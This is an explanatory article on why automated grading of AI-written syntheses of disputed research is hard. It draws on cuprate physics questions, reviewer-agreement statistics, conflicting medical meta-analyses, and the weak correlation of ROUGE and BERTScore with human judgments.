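# Why open-ended synthesis of disputed research is hard to grade automatically

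## Closed questions, open questions and what a grader needs

A literature synthesis combines many studies into an account of what they show together. Scientists write syntheses as review articles, and AI systems now write them on request, often as long reports with citations. Automated grading scores these texts by computer, so developers can compare systems without paying experts to read every answer. It works best when a question has an agreed answer. There is no agreed answer when the literature is contested, meaning that competent readers disagree about what the research shows.

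### Two questions about cuprates

Cuprates are copper-oxide materials, some of which conduct electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) assembled twelve specialists for *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*. The panel wrote 67 questions to test how well large language models (LLMs) know the research on cuprates. Some of the questions have widely agreed answers and some do not.

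One of them is "At what level of doping does the Lifshitz transition occur in LSCO?" LSCO is a cuprate of lanthanum, strontium, copper and oxygen. In the undoped material, each copper site holds one electron, and the electrons repel each other too strongly to move. Replacing some of the lanthanum with strontium removes electrons, which physicists call doping with holes, and the remaining electrons begin to flow. The mobile electrons fill the available states of motion up to a limit, and the boundary between filled and empty states is called the Fermi surface. At the Lifshitz transition, this surface changes from enclosing empty states to enclosing filled ones. The answer is the number of holes per copper atom at which this happens.

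The answer is a number, but published values differ. Proust and Taillefer (2018), in *The remarkable underlying ground states of cuprate superconductors*, put it at about 0.18, and *Charge density waves in cuprate superconductors beyond the critical doping* (2020) puts it near 0.19. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiated roles of Lifshitz transition on thermodynamics and superconductivity in La2-xSrxCuO4*, found a narrow range of 0.206 to 0.214, with an error of 0.01. A review of the measuring technique they used, *Electronic structure of quantum materials studied by angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy* (2020), gives roughly 0.22. Some of the spread may come from how physicists count holes, since the strontium content of a sample and the area of its Fermi surface can yield different figures. A grader therefore needs both a number and a tolerance. A key that accepts only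 0.17 to 0.19 fails an answer taken from the 2023 measurement, while one that accepts 0.18 to 0.22 passes the values from all four publications. Once someone has chosen the range, a grader can apply it without knowing any physics. This is a closed-form question because its answer is short and a grader can check it against one agreed key.

Another of the panel's questions is "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?" Most phase transitions, or changes of state such as melting, happen as the temperature changes. A quantum critical point is a transition at absolute zero that happens as something else changes, here the doping. In cuprates, the suspected point is at the doping where the pseudogap ends. The pseudogap is a phase in which some of the low-energy electron states go missing well above the temperature where superconductivity sets in. If a quantum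 critical point lies at that doping, fluctuations around it might explain several of the strange properties of these metals.

The panel expected a full answer to cover ten lines of evidence:

- electrons whose effective mass diverges, as seen in quantum oscillations
- a peak in the specific heat at low temperature
- a peak in the Hall number, a measure of how many charge carriers there are
- a jump in the density of carriers from x to 1+x, where x is the doping
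- response functions that depend on the ratio of frequency to temperature
- a Fermi surface that grows from broken arcs into a complete contour
- correlation lengths from X-ray diffraction
- kinks in ultrasound measurements
- electrical resistance that stays proportional to temperature down to very low temperatures
- a large thermopower, the voltage that a temperature difference produces

A grader needs this list and must also recognise each item when it is worded differently. A paper can report a specific-heat peak without mentioning quantum criticality. The AI systems the panel tested, from late 2024, missed relevant papers for this reason, and a grader that matches phrases would miss them too.

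The list alone does not settle how much weight each item deserves. One example is the specific heat, the energy needed to warm a material by one degree. According to *Thermodynamic signatures of quantum criticality in cuprates* (2018), the thermal sign of a quantum critical point is a diverging electron mass, which raises the specific heat. In *Normal state specific heat in the cuprates La2-xSrxCuO4 and Bi2+ySr2-x-yLaxCuO6+δ*, Girod, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2021) suppressed superconductivity with magnetic fields of up to 35 tesla and measured LSCO down to half a degree above absolute zero. They confirmed a broad peak near a doping of 0.19 and interpreted it as a typical signature of quantum criticality. Zhong and colleagues calculated the specific heat of LSCO from its measured electron bands and got a peak of about the right height at about the right doping, simply because the Lifshitz transition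 concentrates many electron states there. They think quantum critical fluctuations, if there are any, probably add little to the peak in LSCO. However, their calculation falls about 30% below the measured values at higher doping, and they allow that two related compounds may show a real quantum critical effect.

Other items on the list have similar problems. Zhong and colleagues point out that experiments on LSCO and one other cuprate show no jump in carrier density from x to 1+x over a wide range of doping. *Quantum critical origin of strange-metals at the end of a pseudogap phase* (2025) argues for a quantum critical point in a different family, the nickelates, and notes that researchers have questioned how generally such points are linked to resistance proportional to temperature in hole-doped cuprates. Naqib and Islam (2026), in *Pseudogap in hole doped cuprates*, still describe the origin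 of the pseudogap as highly controversial. The pseudogap may be an early form of superconducting pairing, or a separate kind of order that competes with superconductivity.

A grader marking the Lifshitz question can accept either 0.18 or 0.21, because a sensible tolerance covers the difference. The same difference matters for the critical-point question, because Proust and Taillefer put the end of the pseudogap in LSCO at 0.18 to 0.19. The closer the Lifshitz transition lies to that doping, the harder it is to tell whether the transition or the end of the pseudogap causes the peak.

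### Length, openness and contestedness

The critical-point question is hard to grade for three largely unrelated reasons. Answers to it are long, so each one makes many claims. The question is open, so many different answers would be good. It is also contested, meaning that competent people don't agree on what the answer should conclude.

An answer can be long, open-ended or disputed without being the other two. A table of every published value for the Lifshitz transition is long, but anyone with the papers can check it row by row. "Recommend an introduction to cuprates" is open-ended, and the answer can be a single title. "Does a quantum critical point cause the specific-heat peak in LSCO?" takes one word to answer and leaves no choice about structure or coverage, yet nobody can write an answer key for it without taking a side. Breaking disputed research into yes-or-no questions to make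 it gradable therefore shortens the answers but doesn't remove the dispute.

More checking removes most of the difficulty that a report's length adds. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and a checker judges each correctly 98% of the time. The checker will get about four wrong, and a second independent check, with a closer look wherever the two disagree, will catch most of those errors. The work is slow and dull, but each additional hour improves accuracy.

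Graders can partly deal with openness by collecting more acceptable answers or by narrowing the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) narrowed it in *DeepSynth-Eval*, a test of AI-written survey reports. They observed that a survey of tests for language models may validly sort the tests by the ability tested or by the format of the task, so they took the arrangement in a published survey and told the system to use it. Reports written to the same plan are much easier to compare, but the test no longer measures whether a system can find a good arrangement unaided, which is a fair part of what a reviewer does.

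Checking an answer cannot settle a disputed question. A grader can confirm that an answer reports both specific-heat papers accurately, down to the field strengths, and still not know which reading of the peak is right. Asking more experts does not help either. If 60 of 100 specialists favour one reading, asking 1,000 will measure the split more precisely but will not show which reading is right. New measurements or better arguments might, but producing those is research. A grader can instead assess whether the answer describes the disagreement fairly. That is a reasonable thing to grade, but somebody must then decide which positions to mention and how much weight to give each, and experts can disagree about that too.

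By late 2026, AI systems are very strong at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. AI ability is hard to measure on work that is hard to score, which is a growing problem for evaluators such as the nonprofit METR. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

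### The parts of a grader

An automated grader starts from a key or a set of criteria. For the Lifshitz question, the key is a number with a tolerance. For a synthesis, the grader may use a reference text, which is a human-written review, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that often carry different weights. A program then compares the answer with the key or criteria. It may match numbers, measure how much two texts overlap, or use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. The grader turns the comparison into a verdict, such as right or wrong, a score out of ten, or a preference for one of two answers. Finally, researchers validate the grader by testing whether its verdicts agree with those of people who know the subject. This step is separate from grading, so a grader can produce scores without ever being validated.

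*DeepSynth-Eval* shows the parts at work. Its makers began with published surveys and used a language model to draft both a research request that each survey would answer and a checklist of what a good report should contain. Six computer scientists then screened the drafts, cutting 322 candidate tasks to 96, with about 200 checklist items per task. The system under test receives the request together with the papers that the survey cited, so a poor search cannot spoil its report. A judge model compares the report with each item and records +1 if the report mentions it correctly, 0 if the report omits it and −1 if the report gets it wrong. The program adds up these marks within each group of items and computes

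score = min(1, S / θ)

where S is the sum of the marks and θ is a threshold for "good enough". With ten items and a threshold of eight, a report that gets six right, two wrong and leaves out two has S = 4 and scores 0.5. A report that gets eight right and leaves out two scores 1.

The design suits surveys of methods and datasets, where the items are mostly matters of record. If the checklist were instead the cuprate panel's ten lines of evidence, an answer that listed eight of them and mentioned no objections would get full marks. An answer that mentioned the specific-heat peak but added that ordinary band structure may explain it in LSCO could get +1 for mentioning the item or −1 for contradicting it, depending on the judge. More careful judging would not settle which mark is right, because the checklist item "peak in the specific heat" does not specify whether a good answer must accept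 that evidence or only mention it.

The answer key has to come from somebody's synthesis, and the most explicit procedure for producing one is the systematic review. A review team first writes a protocol, which fixes the question, the kinds of study that count and the planned analysis. The team searches several databases, screens the titles and abstracts, and reads the full text of the studies that remain. The reviewers extract the data from each included study and judge its risk of bias, which is how far its design or conduct may have distorted its result. Then they combine the findings, either in words or by meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies statistically. Many teams finish by rating how certain the overall conclusion is. The team records each decision, so a critic can find the step at which they would have chosen differently. Because these decisions still require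 judgment, two reviewers often screen studies and judge bias independently, and then report how far they agreed.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure of agreement between raters. If two raters mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail and give the same mark to 80 of them, their percent agreement is 80%.

Some of that agreement would come about by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for it:

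κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass half of the answers. If they chose at random, they would both pass an answer 25% of the time and both fail it 25% of the time, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 80% of the answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

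The correction can change the conclusion. Suppose both raters pass 90 of the 100 answers and again agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. The raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance, and they never both fail the same answer. Anyone who reports 80% agreement between a grader and an expert should therefore also report how often each of them passes an answer.

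When graders give scores or rankings instead of pass and fail, researchers measure agreement with rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Suppose experts rank five AI systems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and an automated grader ranks the same systems 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's rho, one measure of rank correlation, uses the difference d between each system's two ranks. If there are no ties, rho equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems. Here the ranks of four systems differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

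Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of systems instead. Five systems make ten pairs. The experts and the grader put eight pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Rho and tau differ here even though they describe the same two rankings, so a reader who compares a rho from one publication with a tau from another can mistake a difference in the measures for a difference in agreement.

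Tau-b is the version that allows for ties, which are common when graders use a scale with only a few points. It divides the difference between the numbers of matching and conflicting pairs by √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)), where P is the total number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. If the grader had given its last two systems the same score, eight pairs would match, one would conflict and one would be tied. Tau-b would then be 7 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.74, which is higher than the grader scored by ranking those two systems.

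Measured agreement between a grader and experts also depends on what researchers correlate. System-level agreement concerns which system is better on average, and instance-level agreement concerns which individual answer is better. Suppose experts prefer system A to system B on 60 of 100 questions, and an automated grader also prefers A on 60. They agree completely at the system level. But their two sets of 60 may share as few as 20 questions, in which case they prefer the same answer only 20% of the time.

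## Why experts who read the same studies reach different conclusions

Researchers have compared the recorded decisions of review teams to find the steps where they differ. Most of these comparisons come from medicine, where several teams often review the same treatment. The studies the teams review are mainly randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance.

### Selecting the studies

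Cochrane is an international organisation whose review teams follow shared methods, and many doctors treat its reviews as the gold standard. In *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic*, Useem, Brennan and colleagues (2015) paired 40 Cochrane meta-analyses from the cardiovascular literature with 40 from outside the organisation. The two meta-analyses in each pair covered the same disease, treatment and outcome, and were published within five years of each other.

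The Cochrane meta-analyses and the others were similar in size, with medians of 5.5 and 6 trials, but they often pooled different trials. Useem and colleagues could compare the trial lists of 34 pairs, which contained 344 trials. Of these, 129 appeared in both meta-analyses of a pair, 111 only in the Cochrane one, and 104 only in the other, so 62.5% of the trials were included by only one team. Leaving out a lopsided pair on omega-3 fatty acids, which accounts for 38 of the unshared trials, lowers the figure only to 59%.

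Useem and colleagues classed 32 pairs of reviews as having different lists of trials. The later team in a pair could have had newer trials, but the researchers counted 15 pairs in which publication order cannot explain the mismatch. For instance, a 2001 meta-analysis of a clot-dissolving drug pooled seven trials, and the Cochrane team that covered the same question in 2004 used only one of them. The remaining differences may come from different searches or different rules about which trials qualify. The comparison cannot distinguish trials a team missed from trials it rejected.

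The results disagreed in 15 of the 40 pairs. In seven, one meta-analysis found a statistically significant effect and the other did not. In three, one effect was at least twice as large as the other. In the remaining five, the effects went in opposite directions, but the estimates either lay close to no effect or were too imprecise to rule it out. The other 25 pairs agreed, often despite including different trials. So, at least for treatments like these, trial selection changes which studies are included more often than it changes the conclusion.

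### Judging the studies

After selecting trials, reviewers judge the risk of bias in each. The tool Cochrane introduced in 2008 has seven items, which reviewers rate as low, unclear or high risk. One is allocation concealment, which means that the staff enrolling patients cannot foresee which treatment the next patient will get. Others cover blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment.

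Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, tested the Cochrane risk of bias tool on 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews. Pairs of outside raters judged each trial without seeing the Cochrane reviewers' ratings and settled their differences by discussion. The study then compared their agreed ratings with the published ones. The median kappa was 0.19 across the tool's items and 0.02 for the overall rating of a trial, where agreement was almost exactly what chance would produce.

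Moseley, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, later found 74 physical therapy trials that two Cochrane reviews had both rated. Agreement on some items was much better. The table gives kappa for each item. The first two columns of figures come from Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, whose weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the last comes from Moseley and colleagues.

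| Item | Outside panel and Cochrane authors | Raters within the outside panel | Two Cochrane reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was produced | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Blinding of patients and therapists | 0.15 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Blinding of those who measure outcomes | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
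| Selective reporting of outcomes | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Other bias | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The −0.04 in the last column for blinding of patients and therapists is misleading. Only 28 trials had two ratings on this item, and the reviews agreed on 25 of them (89%). Therapists know which exercise they are teaching, so most trials get the same poor rating, and chance alone would give about 90% agreement. Missing outcome data is a better example of real disagreement, since the reviews agreed on only 62% of trials.

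The higher figures between Cochrane reviews may also overstate the tool's reliability. Both teams worked within the same organisation and the later team could have read the earlier ratings, whereas the outside panel had neither advantage.

Much of the panel's disagreement with the Cochrane authors was about whether to rate risk as "unclear" or "high". The Cochrane authors rated 66 trials as high risk overall and 33 as unclear, while the panel rated 31 as high and 74 as unclear. Small differences in judgment can change the overall rating, because one item rated high makes the whole trial high risk. Some of the raters may also have been judging different outcomes. In 12 of the 17 reviews, the authors did not specify which outcome their ratings applied to, and a lack of blinding matters more when the outcome is a patient's report of pain than when it is death.

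### Interpreting the results

Teams that choose and judge studies differently end up with different evidence. Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008), in *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, removed that source of disagreement by giving eight experienced reviewers identical material on whether intravenous magnesium soon after a heart attack saves lives. The material came in six packages, in order of publication. Each added new trials, summaries of the review articles of the time and an updated meta-analysis with several kinds of plot. Shrier and colleagues told the reviewers to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere.

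After each package, the readers answered whether magnesium had now been shown to be beneficial, whether it eventually would be, and whether they would recommend it. The table shows their answers to the first and third questions. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of dying were lower with magnesium than without it.

| Trials so far | Patients | Odds ratio, fixed-effect | Odds ratio, random-effects | Benefit shown: agree / unsure / disagree | Would recommend |
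|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | – | – | 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 of 8 |
| 3 | 415 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | 597 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 10 | 3,685 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 5 / 2 / 1 | 5 of 8 |
| 20 | 63,047 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 5 / 0 / 3 | 4 of 8 |
| 23 | 69,505 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 5 / 0 / 3 | 4 of 8 |

The readers disagreed even after ten trials, when the results were fairly consistent and both odds ratios showed a clear benefit. One sceptic thought the effect was too large to believe and suspected publication bias, which arises when disappointing trials go unpublished. Another was almost ready to recommend magnesium but wanted one more large trial.

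The fifth package contained that trial, which had roughly 50,000 patients and found no effect, and from then on the two odds ratios diverged. A meta-analysis is a weighted average of trial results. The fixed-effect model assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and weights each by 1/v, where v is the variance of its result, a measure of imprecision. The random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials and weights each by 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. Suppose a huge trial has v = 0.001 and a small one has v = 0.1. The fixed-effect weights are 1,000 and 10, so the huge trial counts 100 times as much. If τ² is 0.1, the random-effects weights are about 9.9 and 5, so it counts only about twice as much.

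The very large magnesium trial dominates the fixed-effect result, while the small, favourable trials keep much of their influence on the random-effects result. Both calculations are correct, and which one a reader should trust depends on why the small trials looked better. They may have involved different patients or different treatment, in which case the benefit could be real for some people. Or small trials with unfavourable results may be missing from the literature. Between the tenth trial and the last, three readers became less convinced that magnesium had been shown to work, four kept their view and one became more convinced.

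Shrier and colleagues' study cannot establish how often this happens, because it had eight readers from one university and covered one treatment. They also chose that treatment, magnesium, knowing that the evidence conflicted. Puljak, Parmelli and colleagues (2022) found a milder split over another treatment. For *Mitigating Disputes Originated by Multiple Discordant Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, they surveyed clinicians and methodologists, showing them summary tables from four conflicting reviews of clot-dissolving drugs for blockages in the lungs. Of the 34 who answered, 27 made a positive recommendation, mostly a weak one, and seven made a weak negative one. They differed more on the strength of the evidence. For the outcome they considered most important, 19 rated the evidence as high quality, ten as moderate and five as low.

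### Choosing between finished reviews

In 1997, Jadad and two colleagues published a procedure for choosing among reviews that reach different conclusions, and researchers still use it. The user first checks that the reviews ask the same question, and then whether they include the same trials. If they do, the user chooses the highest-quality review. If the trials differ, the user checks whether the reviews had the same selection criteria. If the criteria match, the choice depends on how well the reviewers searched for trials and applied the criteria. Otherwise, it depends on such matters as publication status, the quality of the trials and language restrictions.

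In *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews*, Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues (2022) repeated 21 published uses of a procedure for choosing between conflicting reviews, most of them in orthopaedics. A colleague first removed the original verdicts from the articles. The team chose differently in 13 of the 21 cases, although in four of those 13 they picked the original review along with another.

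Users interpreted the steps differently. Lunny and colleagues took "publication status" to mean whether the reviewers had included unpublished trials, while five of the original groups took it to mean how recent the review was. Twelve groups did not follow the steps in order. The part of the procedure that compares the quality of reviews never applied, because the competing reviews did not contain the same trials in any of the 21 cases.

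The different choices usually led to the same broad finding. In 18 of the 21 cases, the review that Lunny and colleagues chose and the original choice both favoured the treatment or both found no significant effect. A reader who wants only the direction of the effect can therefore often use either review. This comparison ignores the size of the effect, though, so someone writing an answer key that includes it has to choose more carefully. When AI systems are tested against the conclusions of published reviews, that choice determines what their answers are compared with.

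Even one team may not choose consistently. Three of the 21 cases compared two versions of the same operation for spinal fractures. Lunny and colleagues chose the same 2015 meta-analysis in two of these cases. In the third, the original authors had chosen that meta-analysis, but Lunny and colleagues chose a different one.

### Analysing one dataset

Social scientists have also tested expert disagreement by giving many teams the same raw data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Each team received the same international survey data and immigration figures and designed its own analysis.

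The 71 teams that produced numerical results reported 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and most of the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

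Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were not really testing one hypothesis. They could combine two measures of immigration with six measures of support for social policy, and much of the spread was within single teams' results. Engzell also doubts that such data can settle a causal question. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The objection explains much of the spread in the estimates but less of the split in the conclusions, where each team had to say what its own results meant.

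Someone analysing a dataset decides which variables to include and which countries to compare, while someone reading a literature receives finished estimates, each reflecting one team's decisions, and must decide which to trust. The reader encounters the variation that Breznau and colleagues produced on purpose as conflicting papers. The part of their study most like synthesis is the step from a team's estimates to its conclusion, and teams varied in this step too. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in what teams concluded.

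Researchers have also disputed whether political views shaped the results. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to five research design decisions. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but found that the link depended on a coding error, which had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. The evidence for political bias in this experiment is therefore weak.

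### Whether training removes the disagreement

If this disagreement is noise caused by vague instructions and careless raters, better training should remove it. Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, randomly assigned four doctoral students with no experience of rating bias to two kinds of training. All four heard the same one-hour lecture. Two also received detailed instructions and practised on ten articles with feedback, for a total of about eight hours of training. Each pair then rated 56 trials of physical therapy for knee arthritis.

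Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.38 across the items for the pair with minimal training, and from 0.93 to 1.00 for the intensively trained pair. Much disagreement between raters comes from a lack of shared instructions, and a day's work can remove most of it, although this was a very small experiment with only four students.

Agreement with two experienced raters improved less, from 0.10–0.81 with minimal training to 0.41–0.90 with intensive training. On the blinding of outcome assessors, the intensively trained students agreed perfectly with each other, but their agreement with the experienced raters was only 0.41. Perfect agreement between two people doesn't prove they are right, because they can share a misreading. The experienced raters were not a neutral standard either, because they used the same instructions as the trained students and one of them had done the training.

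Those instructions contain judgments that other experts could reject. Da Costa, Resta and colleagues (2014) published them with the plan for the experiment, also titled *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*. The team set cut-offs for how many patients a trial could lose before its missing data counted as a high risk, based partly on evidence and partly on their own experience. Under Cochrane's handbook, raters should consider case by case whether patients and therapists needed to be blinded. The team agreed with that advice but treated blinding as necessary in every trial, reasoning that knowing the treatment could affect the outcomes of these physical therapy trials at least to some degree.

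The panel in the study by Armijo-Olivo and colleagues used a similar cut-off. It rated a trial at high risk of bias from missing data if the trial lost more than 20% of its patients. A trial that lost 20% or fewer was rated at low risk if the researchers had analysed patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. Heavy losses can distort a result, but there is no meaningful difference between losing 19% and losing 21%. Raters who follow the rule will agree about both trials, but experts can still disagree about whether 15% is too many, or whether 25% does no harm when the losses are equal in both groups.

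Rules of this kind are conventions, so they settle disputes only among the people who adopt them. On the overall rating, the panel's raters had a kappa of 0.55 with each other but 0.02 with the Cochrane authors. A detailed marking scheme can likewise make two graders agree with each other without making either agree with the field.

The magnesium readers do not look like noisy raters either. Four of them recommended the treatment after every package except the first, and three never recommended it. Only one changed from no to yes and back again. The readers may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers, but careless guessing would not produce such stable answers. The survey by Puljak and colleagues does show some signs of noise. Seven people graded their recommendation as negative, but only four chose the words "not recommended", so at least three must have combined a negative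 grade with wording that favoured the treatment.

### Errors, values and undetermined evidence

Experts can disagree because one of them made an error, because they have different values, or because the evidence does not settle the question. The magnesium study contains examples of all three, and each kind of disagreement needs a different answer key.

Shrier and colleagues found data-entry errors in their own packages. In one package, an assistant had entered proportions from a 1986 trial as if they were numbers of patients. The team considered the errors too small to have changed anyone's answers. Anyone with the original article can correct a mistake like this, so an answer key needs only the right figure, and a grader can mark any other figure wrong, even if 60 out of 100 experts had copied it.

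A reader who trusts the huge trial and one who thinks the effect varies between patients can both read all 20 trials correctly and still disagree on whether the odds ratio is 1.02 or 0.65. The answer key should accept either view if the answer states the assumption behind it, and reject an answer that reports one odds ratio without acknowledging the other. The key also needs a date, because new evidence could later leave only one right answer.

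Experts who agree on the evidence can still recommend different actions because they weigh benefits and harms differently. Suppose a treatment works with probability p, and does good B if it works and harm H if it doesn't. Giving it is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H/(B + H). Suppose two doctors both put p at 0.7. One weighs the harm and the good equally, so the threshold is 0.5 and that doctor recommends the treatment. The other gives the harm three times as much weight as the good, which raises the threshold to 0.75, and so does not recommend it. The answer key for such a question should not be a bare yes or no, but it can require the answer to state the likely benefits and harms correctly and explain which trade-off leads to which recommendation.

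One of the magnesium readers agreed after 20 trials that the benefit had been shown but still did not recommend the treatment. The reader may have demanded a wide margin of safety, which is a matter of values. The reader could just as easily have had doubts about the evidence, since Shrier and colleagues point out that a doctor can accept a benefit and still think too little is known about side effects. The yes-or-no answers don't show which reason applied, so anyone who builds an answer key from expert verdicts also has to collect the experts' reasons.

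## Comparing an answer with a reference text, or doing without one

Working out which answers a disputed question allows takes a lot of expert time. It is cheaper to take a review that somebody has already written and score new answers by how closely they resemble it. The simplest way to measure resemblance is to count shared words, as ROUGE does. ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for testing summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. The usual score is

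F = 2 × shared items / (items in the answer + items in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Intravenous magnesium reduces mortality after a heart attack" and the answer is "Intravenous magnesium does not reduce mortality after a heart attack". If the program treats "reduce" and "reduces" as the same word, which is a common setting, the answer contains all eight words of the reference plus two more. It scores 16/18, or 0.89, on ROUGE-1 and 0.75 on ROUGE-2. The sentence "Fewer heart attack patients die if they get a magnesium drip" agrees with the reference but scores only 0.42 on ROUGE-1 and 0.12 on ROUGE-2. The problem grows with length, since adding one "not" to a 300-word conclusion lowers ROUGE-1 by less than 0.002.

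### From words to meanings

BERTScore compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word from its context, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. The program matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Die" can then match "mortality", so paraphrasing lowers the score much less.

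Negation remains a problem, because every other word still has a close match. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) measured this in machine translation by keeping a translation fixed, damaging the reference and recording how far the score fell. Adding or removing a negation, which reverses the meaning, lowered BERTScore in most cases, but only by 0.011 on average. That is about a sixth of the 0.068 drop from scrambling or deleting letters in 30% of the reference.

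Entailment metrics deal with negation directly because they use a model trained to judge whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The Pyramid score, for example, splits the source documents into small units of content and measures coverage by counting how many the summary implies. Running it in reverse measures accuracy by counting how many of the summary's units the sources imply.

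This works well for a sentence that reports one study. The conclusion of a synthesis is harder to check because often no single source implies it. For example, several of the small magnesium trials imply that magnesium reduces mortality, and the huge one contradicts this, but no single trial implies that the trials conflict. An entailment model that compares the conclusion with one trial at a time therefore cannot check whether the reviewer weighed the trials sensibly.

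### How the scores compare with human ratings

In a 2022 public competition, teams built systems to read the abstracts of the studies in a Cochrane review and write the review's conclusion. The organisers ranked the entries by ROUGE, BERTScore and Delta-EI, a score that compares the direction of the reported effects. For *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues then had people rate the output of five entries and a baseline system.

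Two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 summaries with the published conclusions. They judged whether each summary was fluent and had the right population, treatment and outcome, which direction of effect it reported, and how strongly it stated the claim. Five raters also made 452 pairwise comparisons, choosing the summary that better reflected the published conclusion. The table ranks the six systems, where 1 is the best.

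| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Human pairwise choice | Human: population, treatment and outcome | Human: direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

SciSpace ranked first or second on ROUGE, BERTScore and three other similarity scores, but last in the pairwise choices. ITTC-2 had the best ROUGE score but did worst on the direction of effect. ROUGE ranks were almost uncorrelated with the pairwise ranks (Spearman's rho = 0.03) and negatively correlated with the ratings of population, treatment and outcome (rho = −0.66).

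With only six systems, though, a few swaps can change rho a lot. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the pairwise choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original one. BERTScore ranked SciSpace first on the summaries that people rated but last on the competition's own leaderboard. The table is therefore weak evidence that the metrics tend to rank systems in the opposite order to people. The evidence that the metrics carry little information is much better, because it comes from hundreds of individual summaries. Across these, the correlations of ROUGE and BERTScore with the human ratings all lay between −0.04 and 0.04. Delta-EI did hardly better on the direction of effect, which it was meant to capture.

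One reason may be that the systems relied on stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, and most of the long repeated phrases came from the conclusions the systems had trained on. A typical phrase is "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that writes this regardless of what the trials found will still share many words with real Cochrane conclusions.

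Only one score clearly tracked a human rating. It counts matching mentions of the population, treatment and outcome, and its correlation with the annotators' judgment of the same three things was 0.36. It measures whether two texts are about the same question, so both magnesium sentences above would get full marks.

The human ratings also have limits. The annotators treated the published conclusion as correct, which is a large assumption when reviews conflict. They agreed well on the direction of effect in the published conclusions (kappa 0.85) but poorly on the strength of the claims (kappa 0.30). Experts who dispute a literature often agree on the direction and differ on the strength, which is where even a careful human comparison with a reference is less reliable.

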